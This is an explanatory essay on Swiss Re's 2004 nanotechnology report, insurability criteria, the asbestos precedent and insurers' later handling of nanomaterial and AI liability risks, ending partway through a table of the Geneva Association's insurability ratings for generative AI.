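# Swiss Re's 2004 nanotechnology report and insurance as a way to govern uncertain technologies

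## What makes a risk insurable, and what Swiss Re said about nanotechnology in 2004

Swiss Re's 2004 report, *Nanotechnology: Small matter, many unknowns*, is about the harm that very small manufactured particles might do to people, the environment and insurance companies. Swiss Re is a Zurich reinsurer, which means it insures other insurers and so carries losses from many of them at once. The report covers nanomaterials, which have particles or structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Manufacturers were already putting them into sun lotions, window coatings and car paint. Swiss Re warned that any harm might be impossible to foresee, slow to appear and shared by many policyholders, a combination that insurers find hard to cover.

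The nanotechnology case bears on whether insurance can make uncertain technologies safer, a question insurers now face again with artificial intelligence. An insurer that pays for the damage a product does has a financial reason to want the product safe. It might therefore reduce harm through its prices, conditions, monitoring and refusals to insure, an idea called regulation by insurance. But an insurer can also protect itself by covering less, which does not make the product safer.

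### How liability insurance and reinsurance work

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to others it has harmed. A paint manufacturer might buy a one-year policy with a $10 million limit. If the paint makes customers ill and a court holds the manufacturer responsible, the insurer pays the damages up to that limit. The people who receive the money have no contract with the insurer, and the sums depend on what courts decide, sometimes decades after the sale.

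Insurers can take on such uncertain debts because they take on many of them. In *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner (1984) described an apparent paradox in which an insurer becomes stable by accepting other people's uncertainties. This is possible because of the law of large numbers. If an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a claim in a given year, it expects one claim. The standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from the average) is also about one claim, so a year with two claims would not be unusual. With 10,000 such policies, the insurer expects 100 claims and the standard deviation is about 10. The typical error therefore falls from 100 per cent of the expected total to 10 per cent.

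All this depends on the claims being independent. For *n* policies, each with probability *p* of a claim and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them, the variance of the total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation for the 10,000 policies from 10 claims to about 100, so claims in the large pool vary as much, relative to its size, as claims in the small one. Berliner therefore insisted that an insurer must select its risks for "sufficient mutual independence" and practise what he called cumulation control. Cumulation, more commonly called accumulation, means many losses from one cause falling on the same insurer or reinsurer.

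Reinsurance spreads risk further. An insurer gives a reinsurer part of its premiums, and the reinsurer pays part of its losses. Berliner pointed out that this lets insurers accept more and larger risks, and lets small insurers compete with large ones. But it also concentrates risks in the reinsurer. Twenty insurers may each cover one manufacturer of the same product and believe themselves well diversified, while a single company reinsures all twenty.

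Liability is even harder to insure when claims are long-tail, arriving years after the exposure that caused them, because an insurer has to set this year's price without knowing what this year's policies will cost. Christopher Parsons gave a British example in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance* (2003). For 1999, the insurer Independent reported claims on its employers' liability business equal to 61 per cent of premiums, while its large competitors reported between 88 and 116 per cent. Independent later collapsed, and its actuarial consultants could not determine how much that business had lost. In Parsons's early 2001 survey of British liability insurers, two-thirds of respondents called the business unattractive or very unattractive. Most of them wrote it mainly or only to support other lines.

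### Berliner's nine criteria

Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* set out nine criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. A risk is insurable here if private insurers can price and carry it on terms that buyers will accept. Later writers sort the criteria into three groups, as Biener and Eling did in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (2012) for insurance sold to poor households.

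| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses are independent, predictable in the mass and outside the policyholder's control |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst event |
| Actuarial | Average loss per event | Moderate |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Losses happen often enough |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Neither side knows much more about the risk than the other |
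| Market | Insurance premium | It covers the insurer's costs, and buyers can afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | Low enough for the insurer to bear, high enough to be worth buying |
| Societal | Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not encourage crime |
| Societal | Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

Berliner's fourth criterion was a high frequency of losses. Biener and Eling replaced it with a large number of policyholders, because a larger pool makes results steadier and because very frequent losses cost so much to process that the premium can exceed the benefit. They also relaxed Berliner's sixth criterion, a sufficient return on capital.

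Later restatements call the fifth criterion "information asymmetry", which covers two problems. Adverse selection arises before the sale, when the people most likely to claim are also the keenest to buy and the insurer cannot tell them apart from other buyers. In an example from the Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, an insurer that priced for an expected cost of $10 per $1,000 of cover might end up with a group that costs $20. If it raises its rates to match, ordinary buyers leave. Moral hazard arises after the sale, because people tend to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A paint manufacturer with full cover, for example, has less reason to pay for another year of safety tests.

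Moral hazard is an old objection to liability insurance. French companies began to insure drivers of horses and carriages against liability for accidents in the 1820s. According to Parsons, they struggled against repeated attempts to suppress the policies until a senior tribunal declared them valid in 1845. Critics feared that people insured against the results of their carelessness would become more careless. Insurers have partial answers to moral hazard. For cyber insurance, the Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research body, lists deductibles, which leave the first part of any loss with the policyholder, and an assessment of the buyer's risk.

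Few risks meet all nine criteria. The Geneva Association rated even everyday cyber risks, such as data breaches, as highly problematic on randomness and independence, but insurers still sell cyber cover. The Geneva Association (2025) also applied the criteria to generative AI and called the exercise inherently subjective. *The Insurability of New Liability Risks* starts from a similar caution by Walter Karten, who wrote in 1997 that "insurability knows no basic formula". The criteria are best used to identify where cover will be narrow, expensive or absent.

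### The 2004 report and its scope

Annabelle Hett wrote *Nanotechnology* with several contributors. She had trained as a veterinarian and had worked on BSE, or mad cow disease, at the Swiss Federal Veterinary Office before she joined Swiss Re in 2002, where she ran SONAR, the company's system for spotting new risks early. Swiss Re printed the English edition twice, in April and November 2004, and presented it at a media conference in London in May. Its printed reference list does not include Berliner, though he had written from the same company twenty years earlier. (The list is a selection; readers could order a longer bibliography.)

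Much of the public argument about nanotechnology in those years concerned "grey goo", a swarm of intelligent, self-copying particles that makes the Earth uninhabitable. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had popularized the idea. Swiss Re classed nano-robots, self-assembly and artificial intelligence as advanced nanotechnology and set them aside as distant. It covered only nanoparticles in products already on sale or close to it, because these might one day matter for liability insurance.

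Size was a concern because a material ground down to nanoparticles can behave differently. An insulator may conduct electricity, for example, and an insoluble substance may dissolve. The particles also travel differently. The report treated it as certain that some pass from the lungs into the bloodstream, but left open whether they pass through the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration classed the nanoparticles in sunscreens as a variation of the bulk material, so the maker of titanium dioxide nanopowder needed no separate registration or new tests. The safety sheet for workers who handled the powder recommended a type of dust mask known to give only limited protection.

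More important for an insurer, Swiss Re observed in the introduction that products with nanoparticles were already on the market and that existing insurance treaties generally covered them. A treaty is a standing contract under which a reinsurer accepts a whole class of an insurer's business. By 2004, the industry was therefore already insuring nanotechnology risks it had not priced. Insurers now call it silent coverage when an old policy covers a new risk that it neither names nor excludes.

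### Evolutionary, revolutionary and phantom risks

Swiss Re begins chapter 7, on the implications for insurance, by asking why nanotechnology should trouble insurers when so many other technologies had not. Insurers had readily accepted the change from riveting to welding, from metal to plastic and from the carriage to the car. Swiss Re called such developments evolutionary. They bring new kinds of accident, but the accidents happen one at a time and soon enough for insurers to adjust, even if they only react. A risk is revolutionary if nobody can assess its potential for damage in advance.

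The report distinguishes two kinds of revolutionary risk. With the first, claimants can eventually trace the harm to its source. The second, which it calls phantom risks, are perceived threats for which science can neither establish a causal link nor rule one out. An earlier Swiss Re booklet had classed the electromagnetic fields known as "electrosmog" as a phantom risk, and argued that insurers had more to fear from social and political change, and from lawsuits by anxious people, than from any effect on health. For nanotechnology, Swiss Re leaned towards real harm with a traceable cause. It thought claimants might well be able to prove where a particle came from, who made it and what it had done to them. An engineered particle can often be traced to one manufacturer, unlike diesel soot, which is everywhere and has no single maker. That helps injured people claim compensation and makes a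 payout by the manufacturer's insurer more likely.

An insurer can handle a new kind of claim if it can imagine the scenario and estimate the number and size of the claims. It loses that ability when a defect affects every unit of a product and stays hidden for years, because each year of sales exposes more people. If a million people start using a product each year and the harm takes fifteen years to appear, fifteen million will have used it before anyone has a reason to stop, and many more claims will follow the first. Swiss Re said that the potential loss from a new medicine grows with both the delay before side effects appear and the drug's market share. The route of exposure also matters. Swiss Re thought a rough estimate was possible if nanoparticles reached people only through food, medicines and personal care products, but impossible if they spread into air and drinking water.

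These worries fall mostly under the first three of Berliner's criteria: losses that share a cause, a worst case with no apparent limit, and an average loss that nobody can calculate. Information asymmetry hardly matters here because the manufacturers did not know the risks either, so an insurer could not learn them by questioning its policyholder more closely. According to the report, toxicological studies had often failed for lack of money because sponsors preferred scientific progress and valuable patents.

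### The comparison with asbestos

Asbestos was the obvious precedent, and Swiss Re used it with some care. Industry had valued the mineral because it was durable and did not burn. Its fibres did harm through their shape and size rather than chemical toxicity, which made the parallel with nanoparticles plausible. The report compares the two in an eleven-row table.

| Aspect | Nanotechnology | Asbestos |
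|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer known | Yes | Yes |
| Defined substance | No | Yes |
| Worldwide dissemination | Yes | Yes |
| Wide range of use | Yes | Yes |
| Acutely toxic | No | No |
| Persistent | In some cases | Yes |
| Long-term effect | Conceivable | Yes |
| Risks | Unknown | Cancer |
| Potential for a claims series | Yes | Yes |
| Potential for accumulation | Yes | Yes |
| Agent provable by analysis | Yes | Yes |

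Seven rows of the table match and four do not. The matching rows describe how claims would spread and accumulate, and whom claimants could sue, if there were an injury. The rows that differ include whether there is a lasting effect and what it is, and everything else depends on those. The table therefore supports the claim that if some nanomaterial turned out to cause chronic disease, the losses could take the same form as asbestos losses, but it does not estimate how likely that is.

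Headlines at the time overstated the physical resemblance between nanomaterials and asbestos. Specialist articles had pointed out that some carbon nanotubes, hollow cylinders a few nanometres across, resemble asbestos fibres in shape and size. Swiss Re replied that nanotubes made up only a small part of nanomaterial production, and that particles of other shapes, which made up far more of it, deserved closer scrutiny. It wanted readers to learn from asbestos that harm can be delayed, because the danger from nanomaterials was probably chronic and might take a long time to appear.

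The report shows how long the delay can be with a timeline of asbestos, taken from a 2001 study by David Gee and Morris Greenberg for the European Environment Agency. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned of the "evil" effects of asbestos dust in 1898. A French factory report counted 50 deaths among female textile workers in 1906. In 1911 and 1917, the British Factory Department found too little evidence to act. In 1918, American insurers refused to insure asbestos workers because they assumed that conditions in the industry were harmful. A 1930 inquiry found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of long-term workers at a factory in Rochdale, and Britain regulated dust in manufacturing the next year. France and the European Union did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1998–99.

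The European ban came eighty years after the insurers' refusal. The 1918 entry concerns cover for the workers who breathed the dust, not liability cover for the companies that employed them or sold the product, so it doesn't show that insurers as a whole foresaw what was coming. It does show that some of them recognised the danger and acted on it in their own business. Nothing in the timeline suggests that refusing these workers cover made a factory cleaner or prompted a regulator to act.

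### How Swiss Re told insurers to protect themselves

Swiss Re never called nanotechnology uninsurable in the report, though its position there involves some tension. In the introduction, it held that insurers can responsibly support a new technology only if they can evaluate and calculate its risks, a condition repeated in the press release that launched the report (Swiss Re, 2004). In Chapter 7, however, it conceded that insurers would have to live for a long time without knowing either the probability or the size of a loss. Where a liability risk is incalculable, Swiss Re advised, the insurer should restrict its commitment so that "he can at least assess his own worst-case loss scenario". The insurer then needs to know the limit of its own share of the loss, but not the total harm.

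Several contract terms serve that purpose. The first is claims-made cover, which pays only for claims made during the policy period. The older alternative, occurrence cover, pays for injuries that happened during the policy period, whenever the claim arrives, so an insurer might have to pay in 2034 on a policy it sold in 2004. Claims-made cover lets the insurer close its books much sooner. It also lets the insurer raise the price or add an exclusion (wording that removes a named risk from cover) once the first claims come in, which is when the manufacturer most needs the policy.

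A claims series clause assigns all claims that share one cause, such as one defective product, to a single policy year, ideally the one in which the first loss became known. It is meant to prevent what insurers call the stacking of limits. Suppose a manufacturer buys ten annual policies in a row from the same insurer, each with a limit of $10 million, and one defect in its product then causes $100 million of injury claims, spread evenly over the ten years. If each policy covers its own year's claims, the insurer pays ten limits, or $100 million. If a series clause assigns every claim to the first year, the insurer pays one limit, $10 million, and the other $90 million falls on the manufacturer or, if the manufacturer is judgment-proof (has too few assets to pay), on the people it injured.

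Swiss Re accepted that a manufacturer might need more protection against a claims series, but wanted it provided through a suitably defined cover period and an openly agreed high limit, rather than through policies that happened to overlap. The report also recommended assigning losses to an event where possible, because cover for an event has a fixed maximum, and it asked for precise definitions of when a loss has occurred. It ruled out cover for "fear of claims", by which it seems to have meant demands for compensation from people who fear a future illness but do not have one. This exclusion deals with phantom risks, where fear may be the only damage anyone can show.

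Series clauses apply to one contract at a time, but the danger to a reinsurer comes from losses on many contracts at once. Suppose that twenty manufacturers like the one in the example all used the same particle, and that one reinsurer had agreed to pay half of each insurer's losses. It would owe $1 billion without series clauses and $100 million with them. Even with the clauses, it would face twenty losses from one cause, and it can prepare for them only if it knows which of its treaties expose it to the particle.

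### What it asked of everyone else

This need for knowledge explains why the report spends so many pages on vocabulary. Nanomaterials had no agreed naming system in 2004, and two particles of the same substance could behave quite differently if one had a coating. Swiss Re argued that without common terms, researchers could not compare their results, regulators could not write rules and underwriters could not word a policy. If terms were agreed, governments might consider requiring companies to disclose the nanomaterials in their products, and insurers could then find those products in their portfolios.

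Swiss Re also called for tests of long-term toxicity, using new methods if necessary, with the cost shared by industry, governments and research institutes. Until the results were known, it wanted the precautionary principle to apply "whatever the difficulties", above all for people who handled nanoparticles at work. The principle is to take protective measures against a possible serious harm before science has confirmed it or ruled it out. This was a fairly strong position for a financial company with industrial clients. In the same chapter, however, Swiss Re conceded that nobody wants to pay for protection that proves unnecessary, and it left open which measures to take and when.

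Last, the report urged an open dialogue among manufacturers, scientists, authorities and the public, and made insurers responsible for leading it, "including with lawmakers". The industry had learned from genetic engineering that public protest can slow a technology, and Swiss Re expected nanotechnology to become a public issue sooner or later.

Most of these measures could have reduced harm as well as insurers' losses if others had adopted them, but the report relied on persuasion to get them adopted. It said that to assess the risk, an insurer must know what precautions a manufacturer takes. But chapter 7 does not suggest charging a lower premium to a company that tests its particles, or making testing a condition of cover.

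## How the report was received and what happened to nanomaterial risk

### The headlines of May 2004

Swiss Re launched its report in London on 10 May 2004. In the press release, Annabelle Hett said that nanoparticles would be dangerous only if some of them had harmful properties, not merely because they were everywhere. She said researchers had done too little work to tell whether any did. Insurance Journal reported that Bruno Porro, the company's chief risk officer, talked about attractive products and economic growth.

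Hett was blunter at the conference. "You could wake up and have a huge wave of claims potentially," she said, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in *Fish tale retold, but maybe not reinsured* (2004), a post on the nanotechnology blog Nanobot. The blogger's summary was that Swiss Re might reconsider its cover because of some fish. In a recent experiment, largemouth bass exposed to buckyballs (hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms) had suffered damage to the fats in their brains. On 26 May, CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reported in *Insurance industry warned of nanotechnology risks* that Swiss Re had advised insurers they "may need to reconsider covering" nanotechnology products.

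Chapter 7 of the report gave milder advice, that insurers should cap their potential losses and continue to provide cover, and that covering uncertain ventures would help technical progress. The asbestos headlines also went further than the text. PropertyCasualty360's *Nanotechnology The Next Asbestos?* discusses lungs, brains and refuse dumps, but mentions asbestos only in the headline. Swiss Re was partly responsible, since it had printed a table comparing nanotechnology with asbestos. Edi Schmid, one of its senior risk officers, also told a conference in Frankfurt that claims might reach a similar scale to asbestos claims, according to Risk.net's *Swiss Re: nanotech potentially huge problem*.

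### Campaigners, scientists and manufacturers

The ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign group, had wanted a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles since 2002 and found the report useful. Its *Nanotech News in Living Colour* (2004) said that the unknown risks "could make nanotechnology un-insurable", which Swiss Re had not said. It then asked who would develop such products if insurers would not protect the manufacturers. The group also reprinted a table of early warnings and late responses from the European Environment Agency study that Swiss Re had used for its asbestos timeline, and added a row for nanoparticles. Swiss Re, however, had asked for precautions but not for a halt to sales. Other campaigners did not want a halt either. A 2003 report for the Greenpeace Environmental Trust called a moratorium impractical and probably damaging.

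Britain's national academies of science and engineering published their own assessment on 29 July. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) agreed with Swiss Re that research into health effects was urgent, but identified present hazards only in manufactured particles and tubes that are free rather than embedded in another material. A nanotube locked inside a tennis racket is therefore a much smaller worry than one floating in factory air. The academies recommended against releasing free nanoparticles into the environment, for example to clean up polluted soil, until scientists had done the necessary research. In the British trade press, Michael Faulkner compared their findings with Hett's and concluded that the government was under pressure to answer insurers' concerns.

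Manufacturers mostly disputed the evidence. Charles Gause of Luna Innovations, an American nanotechnology company, told Bloomberg that the fish study warranted more data rather than an "emotional" response. The consultancy Cientifica worried more about how others would react. It wrote that anyone making or using nanomaterials was "at the mercy of both insurers and regulators" and that a single accident might provoke a reaction against the whole field, according to Times Higher Education's *Nano businesses at risk from regulators and insurers, says Cientifica* (2005).

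### What insurers did

The German insurer Allianz gave the industry's fullest reply in 2005 with *Small sizes that matter*. It prepared the report in co-operation with the OECD, but the opinions are Allianz's alone. Allianz was already covering many companies that made or used nanomaterials, and it described this "innocent" acceptance of risk as typical of a technology's early years. It decided against a general exclusion because the field was too varied and its terms too loosely defined, the public's exposure was still low, and the variety of uses spread the risk across its portfolio.

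Allianz also thought the asbestos comparison unhelpful. Asbestos had cost American insurers and reinsurers about $135 billion by then, and Allianz argued that sums of that size discourage careful analysis. The two companies also disagreed about what claimants could prove. Swiss Re expected that an injured person could often trace a particle to its maker. Allianz expected nanoparticles to be one of many contributors to an illness, alongside smoking and genes, so a claimant in Europe would struggle to show that they were the main cause. Both could be right, because a laboratory may be able to identify who made a particle found in a lung but not whether it caused the disease.

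Allianz went further than Swiss Re on safety. It argued that the quality of a company's risk management determines whether a hazard turns into harm, and that an insurer can help because it sees how a variety of clients work. It promised to monitor the science and question clients where doubts arose, and said it might exclude particular uses, such as cleaning up pollution with free nanoparticles. But it did not make cover conditional on any test or precaution.

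Lloyd's of London, a market in which separate underwriters sell insurance, placed nanotechnology high on its list of emerging risks. Insurance Journal's *Nanotechnology presents great opportunity, but the impact on insurance is still unknown* (2008) reported that opinions at the launch of Lloyd's report in December 2007 ranged from fear of "the next asbestos" to the view that the concern was overblown. Lloyd's (2007) wrote in *Nanotechnology Recent Developments, Risks and Opportunities* that "we simply do not know" whether nanoparticles could cause chronic disease as asbestos does. It suggested that underwriters consider claims-made cover and a cap on total payments under each policy, much as Swiss Re had. It also urged the industry to lobby for clearer regulation, because gaps in the rules had hurt insurers before.

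The first American exclusion came in September 2008 from Continental Western, a group of four insurers. It removed cover for any injury or damage related to nanotubes or nanotechnology "in any form", saying it did not want to carry "unknown and unknowable risks". It cited the asbestos precedent and recent reports that some nanotubes behaved like asbestos fibres. The exclusion defined nanotechnology very broadly, as engineering at a molecular or atomic level. Technology Law Source's *First Commercial Insurance Exclusion for Nanotechnology* (2008) pointed out that its definition of nanotubes would cover a hollow carbon-fibre fishing rod. The group took the documents off its website the same day, after a news service reported on them. Foresight Institute's *One Insurer Excludes Nanotechnology from Policies* (2008) records that an industry newsletter called the decision "not well thought out".

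The exclusion still took effect on 15 November, according to Vorys' *Nanotechnology Excluded from Insurance* (2008), a law firm's note to clients. It applied to policies for garages and haulage companies as well as general liability, so many of the affected businesses would have had no say in how nanotubes were made or tested. In *Giving new meaning to the phrase "Insuring the safety of nanomaterials"*, Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund suggested that a series of exclusions might help win more public money for safety research. But Law360's *Evolving Insurance Coverage For Nanotechnology Risks* (2016) found that such exclusions had not become widespread.

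Lexington, another American insurer, took the opposite course in March 2010 by launching LexNanoShield, a policy for companies that make nanomaterials or use them in their processes. Technology Law Source's *Lexington Insurance Company Introduces LexNanoShield* (2010) called it the first of its kind in the United States, as far as its writers knew. The policy included legal, technical and loss-control advice, which makes it the clearest case of an insurer offering help with safety along with cover. However, Law360's account of the terms mentions no safety standard that buyers had to meet.

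Those terms were also narrow. The policy treated bodily injury much as an ordinary liability policy did, but it was claims-made, counted legal defence costs towards the limit, and capped each of its two product-recall covers at $100,000. The Law360 article, written by two lawyers, argued that this design ruled out long-tail claims, the kind Swiss Re had feared. It suggested that a company with substantial resources might do better with its existing general policy, which did not name the risk, since courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

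According to Law360, most insurers kept their old policy wording and would dispute coverage if claims came, perhaps by calling stray nanoparticles a pollutant or by denying that exposure alone is an injury. A typical insurer might not even ask whether a company's products contained nanomaterials, and without asking, it could not charge less for safer ones.

Zurich was still only warning about nanotechnology in March 2014. Ian Price, one of its senior underwriters, said that nobody knew the long-term effects of particles that had built up in the body, according to a summary by the Food Packaging Forum. Zurich called nanotechnology an emerging risk and described insurers as cautious, but it announced no exclusion and no requirements for policyholders. It also said, as Nanowerk (2014) reported, that the producer or user of a product may not know that it contains nanoparticles.

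In 2015 the reinsurer Gen Re tried to make monitoring more systematic. With a Swiss consultancy, The Innovation Society, it scored 17 nanomaterials on nine criteria, including toxicity, regulation, reputation and accumulation. Five rated as high risk, eight as medium and four as low. The score averages the criteria, so it measures danger to an insurer rather than to health. Nanosilver, for example, rated high partly because many products contain it and because campaigners and the media were watching it. Gen Re advised insurers to train their underwriters and find out which materials, uses and producers were in their portfolios. It conceded that its system was not enough for actuarial work, and it did not propose making cover conditional on precautions.

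### How insurers judged the risk

Researchers at the University of Limerick interviewed insurance and nanoscience experts, then used the answers to design a questionnaire for 31 insurers, 103 lay people and a group of nanoscientists. Nanowerk's *How the insurance market perceives nanotechnology risks* (2014) reports that over 64 per cent of the insurers were only vaguely familiar with nanotechnology terms, and about a quarter had a moderate working knowledge.

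The largest reported gap between insurers and scientists concerned workers. Nearly 60 per cent of the scientists thought nanomaterials posed a high risk to workers' health, against 32 per cent of the insurers, who worried relatively more about consumers and the public. The sample was so small that the 32 per cent represents ten people, so the figures are a rough guide at best. But the gap matters because, as Bergamaschi, Murphy and colleagues point out in *Impact and effectiveness of risk mitigation strategies*, workers are likely to meet free nanoparticles earlier and in larger amounts than anyone else. Gen Re also thought it easier to establish what caused an illness when the exposure happened at work.

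The same group of researchers argued for years that insurers lacked the data to do their job. Murphy, Mullins and colleagues (2018) warned in *Insuring Nanotech Requires Effective Risk Communication* that companies using nanotechnology might be unable to operate in many parts of the world without liability cover. In December 2021, when insurers had been covering nanomaterials for at least seventeen years, an EU-funded project submitted Murphy, Mullins and colleagues' *Draft guidelines regarding the correct implementation of risk transfer in insurance models* (2021).

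### What toxicologists and regulators changed

Toxicologists did more than insurers to identify which nanomaterials were worrying. In May 2008 a team at the University of Edinburgh reported that some carbon nanotubes could be as harmful as asbestos if people inhaled enough of them, as PropertyCasualty360's *Liability claim nightmares can emerge from miracle* (2009) recounts. The team had injected nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice, where the lining resembles the lining around the lungs. Long, thin nanotubes caused inflammation and scar-like lesions, as long asbestos fibres do, while short or tangled ones did not. The pilot study lasted days and did not test whether inhaled nanotubes reach the lining of the chest or whether the lesions become cancer.

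In a longer experiment in Japan, Kasai and colleagues (2016) had rats breathe MWCNT-7, a long, rigid type of nanotube, for two years. The rats developed more lung cancers at the higher doses but no mesothelioma, the cancer most closely associated with asbestos. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had already classed MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on animal evidence, but had found too little evidence to classify other carbon nanotubes. These results partly support Swiss Re's concern about chronic harm. They also suggest that Swiss Re was too quick to play down the risks of nanotubes relative to particles of other shapes.

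Regulators moved more slowly. Allianz had complained in 2005 that REACH, the chemicals law the EU was then preparing, did not account for the effects of particle size. Since January 2020, REACH has required companies to give specific information on the nanoforms of the substances they register, which comes close to the disclosure that Swiss Re wanted. In 2015, according to Gen Re, companies in the United States had no general duty to declare nanomaterials.

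Insurers probably deserve little credit for this. ETC Group's survey of government activity in spring 2004 shows that American agencies were already drafting workplace guidance and planning a $3 million inhalation study that included nanotubes. Swiss Re brought a commercial perspective to a discussion that scientists had begun. Insurers did change some contract terms and build systems to monitor the risk.

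### The missing claims

The wave of claims had not come by 2020, when the EU-funded Gov4Nano project's *Report on information needs of the (re-)insurance industry* concluded that there had been "no nanotechnology-specific loss". The project had planned an information service for insurers, but after nine months of presentations and meetings it found that insurers had no time for the subject. Its evidence on claims is thin, since only one insurance expert agreed to an interview. Law360 had reached a similar view in 2016, reporting only one known published case of a worker made ill by nanomaterials (nickel), which did not appear to have led to a lawsuit. Claimants in litigation over metal hip implants had argued that wear created cobalt nanoparticles, but those particles were not part of the product's design.

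In the best-known scare, a bathroom sealant called Magic Nano gave around 100 users breathing problems, some severe. German authorities concluded in 2006 that nanoparticles were not the cause. According to Gov4Nano, insurers learned from the affair to pay more attention to damage to a technology's reputation.

None of this proves Swiss Re wrong, because sixteen years is a short time for diseases like those caused by asbestos to emerge. Britain did not regulate asbestos dust until thirty-three years after Lucy Deane warned about it, and researchers did not identify mesothelioma in workers and the public until 1959–60. In 2019 a forum of insurers' chief risk officers still rated nanotechnology a medium risk and expected its first significant impact within one to five years.

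Precautions may also have prevented some injuries. If so, insurers might deserve part of the credit. An Allianz risk engineer told Gov4Nano in 2019 that the company assesses a client's liability based on both the inherent risk and how well the client manages it. That is close to regulation by insurance, but Gov4Nano gives no example of a manufacturer that changed its practice because of such an assessment.

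Or the risk may have been small from the start. Many products hold their nanoparticles in a solid material, and the Edinburgh results implicated only nanotubes of a certain shape.

The number of nanomaterial claims also depends on how insurers label them. The Allianz engineer said there had been "very few or non-nanospecific" claims, and Gov4Nano's contact explained that insurers no longer saw a need for the "nano" label. If a worker fell ill from breathing fine titanium dioxide, the insurer might well record the claim as ordinary occupational lung disease.

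## How insurers and reinsurers have treated AI risk

### Swiss Re's warnings about AI

Swiss Re's 2004 report mentioned artificial intelligence only to set it aside as a distant form of advanced nanotechnology. The company returned to AI through SONAR, its early-warning system, which Annabelle Hett had run and which now produces a yearly public report. The 2017 edition treated AI legislation as an emerging issue. The 2024 edition warned that insurers might be covering AI losses unintentionally, and drew a lesson from "silent cyber".

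About twenty years ago, insurers realised that their ordinary property and liability policies were covering hacking and data breaches that nobody had priced. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes the same situation with AI. General liability, professional and cyber policies covered AI losses because their wording did not exclude them. Coverage lawyers now call this "silent AI". Nanomaterials were covered in the same way in 2004.

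Swiss Re's *SONAR 2025* (2025) includes AI in two of its eight emerging risks. One is deepfake fraud against insurers. The other is new technology in health care, where a failure of AI or robot-assisted surgery could lead to claims against the manufacturer or the clinic. The same edition lists plastic particles, which may bring liability lawsuits if science links them to disease. This warning is close to the one Swiss Re gave about nanoparticles in 2004.

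Swiss Re's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026) identifies growing reliance on a few cloud and AI providers as a source of accumulation risk. Swiss Re also expects AI to bring in business, since data centres and power plants need insurance.

### One defect, thousands of policyholders

Many unrelated companies now run their hiring, lending, medical or customer service software on the same few AI models, so a defect in one model can affect every company that uses it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes the remark in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

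Suppose that 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance in any year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, an insurer can expect ten a year, costing $1 million, and a year with twenty-five would be exceptional. If instead the only possible cause is a defect that would hit every business at once, the expected cost is still $1 million a year, but there are no claims in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion of claims in the remaining year. An insurer that charged only the expected cost would need a thousand years of premiums to pay them.

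The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update from one security company disabled computers around the world, showed that a single fault in ordinary software can already affect many businesses at once. With AI, the losses may also fall under several kinds of policy. A hospital would claim on its malpractice cover and an employer on its employment cover, so a reinsurer that checks each class of business separately could miss that the claims share a cause.

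Swiss Re feared this kind of accumulation in 2004, but harm from nanomaterials might have stayed hidden for years, whereas a defective model could cause thousands of losses within days. Claims-made cover deals with late claims but does little about simultaneous ones. A claims series clause would not help much either, because it limits what one policyholder can recover, and these losses would fall under thousands of separate policies.

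A developer can correct a model it hosts for its customers, whereas nobody can remove particles from people's lungs. But some AI defects could also be slow to appear. A biased hiring tool might reject good applicants for years before anyone compares the results. Lyons gives another example, in which an AI vision system passes an entire run of defective products before a person notices. That would lead to a series of claims involving one manufacturer, and insurers already know how to limit their losses from such a series.

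### The Geneva Association's survey and verdicts

The most systematic study of whether insurers can cover these risks is *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), published by the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. It reports a survey of 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90 per cent saw a need for cover against AI risks. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums to get it, though fewer than 40 per cent of respondents at the smallest firms said so.

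Respondents worried most about cyberattacks, then about liability to customers and suppliers. More than 60 per cent of medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI. Some of them were probably relying on silent coverage, which an insurer can remove at the next renewal. Demand was higher among firms that used AI often or had already suffered a severe failure, which may indicate adverse selection. These answers are statements of intent from early 2025, and a firm may be less willing to pay when it sees the actual price and limit.

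Jia and colleagues then assessed generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for insurability, rating each one under traditional insurance as presenting minimal challenges, some challenges or an outright violation. They found the most serious problems with three of the criteria, all actuarial.

| Criterion | Violated? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | No | Without systematic checks on outputs, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
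| Maximum possible loss | Yes | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss per event | Yes | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | No | Data are scarce now but should be sufficient in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Yes | Insurers struggle to verify the systems and how businesses manage them |
| Insurance premium | No | Uncertainty raises prices, which small firms may not be able to afford |
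| Cover limits | No | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | No | Harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
| Legal restrictions | No | Law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing |

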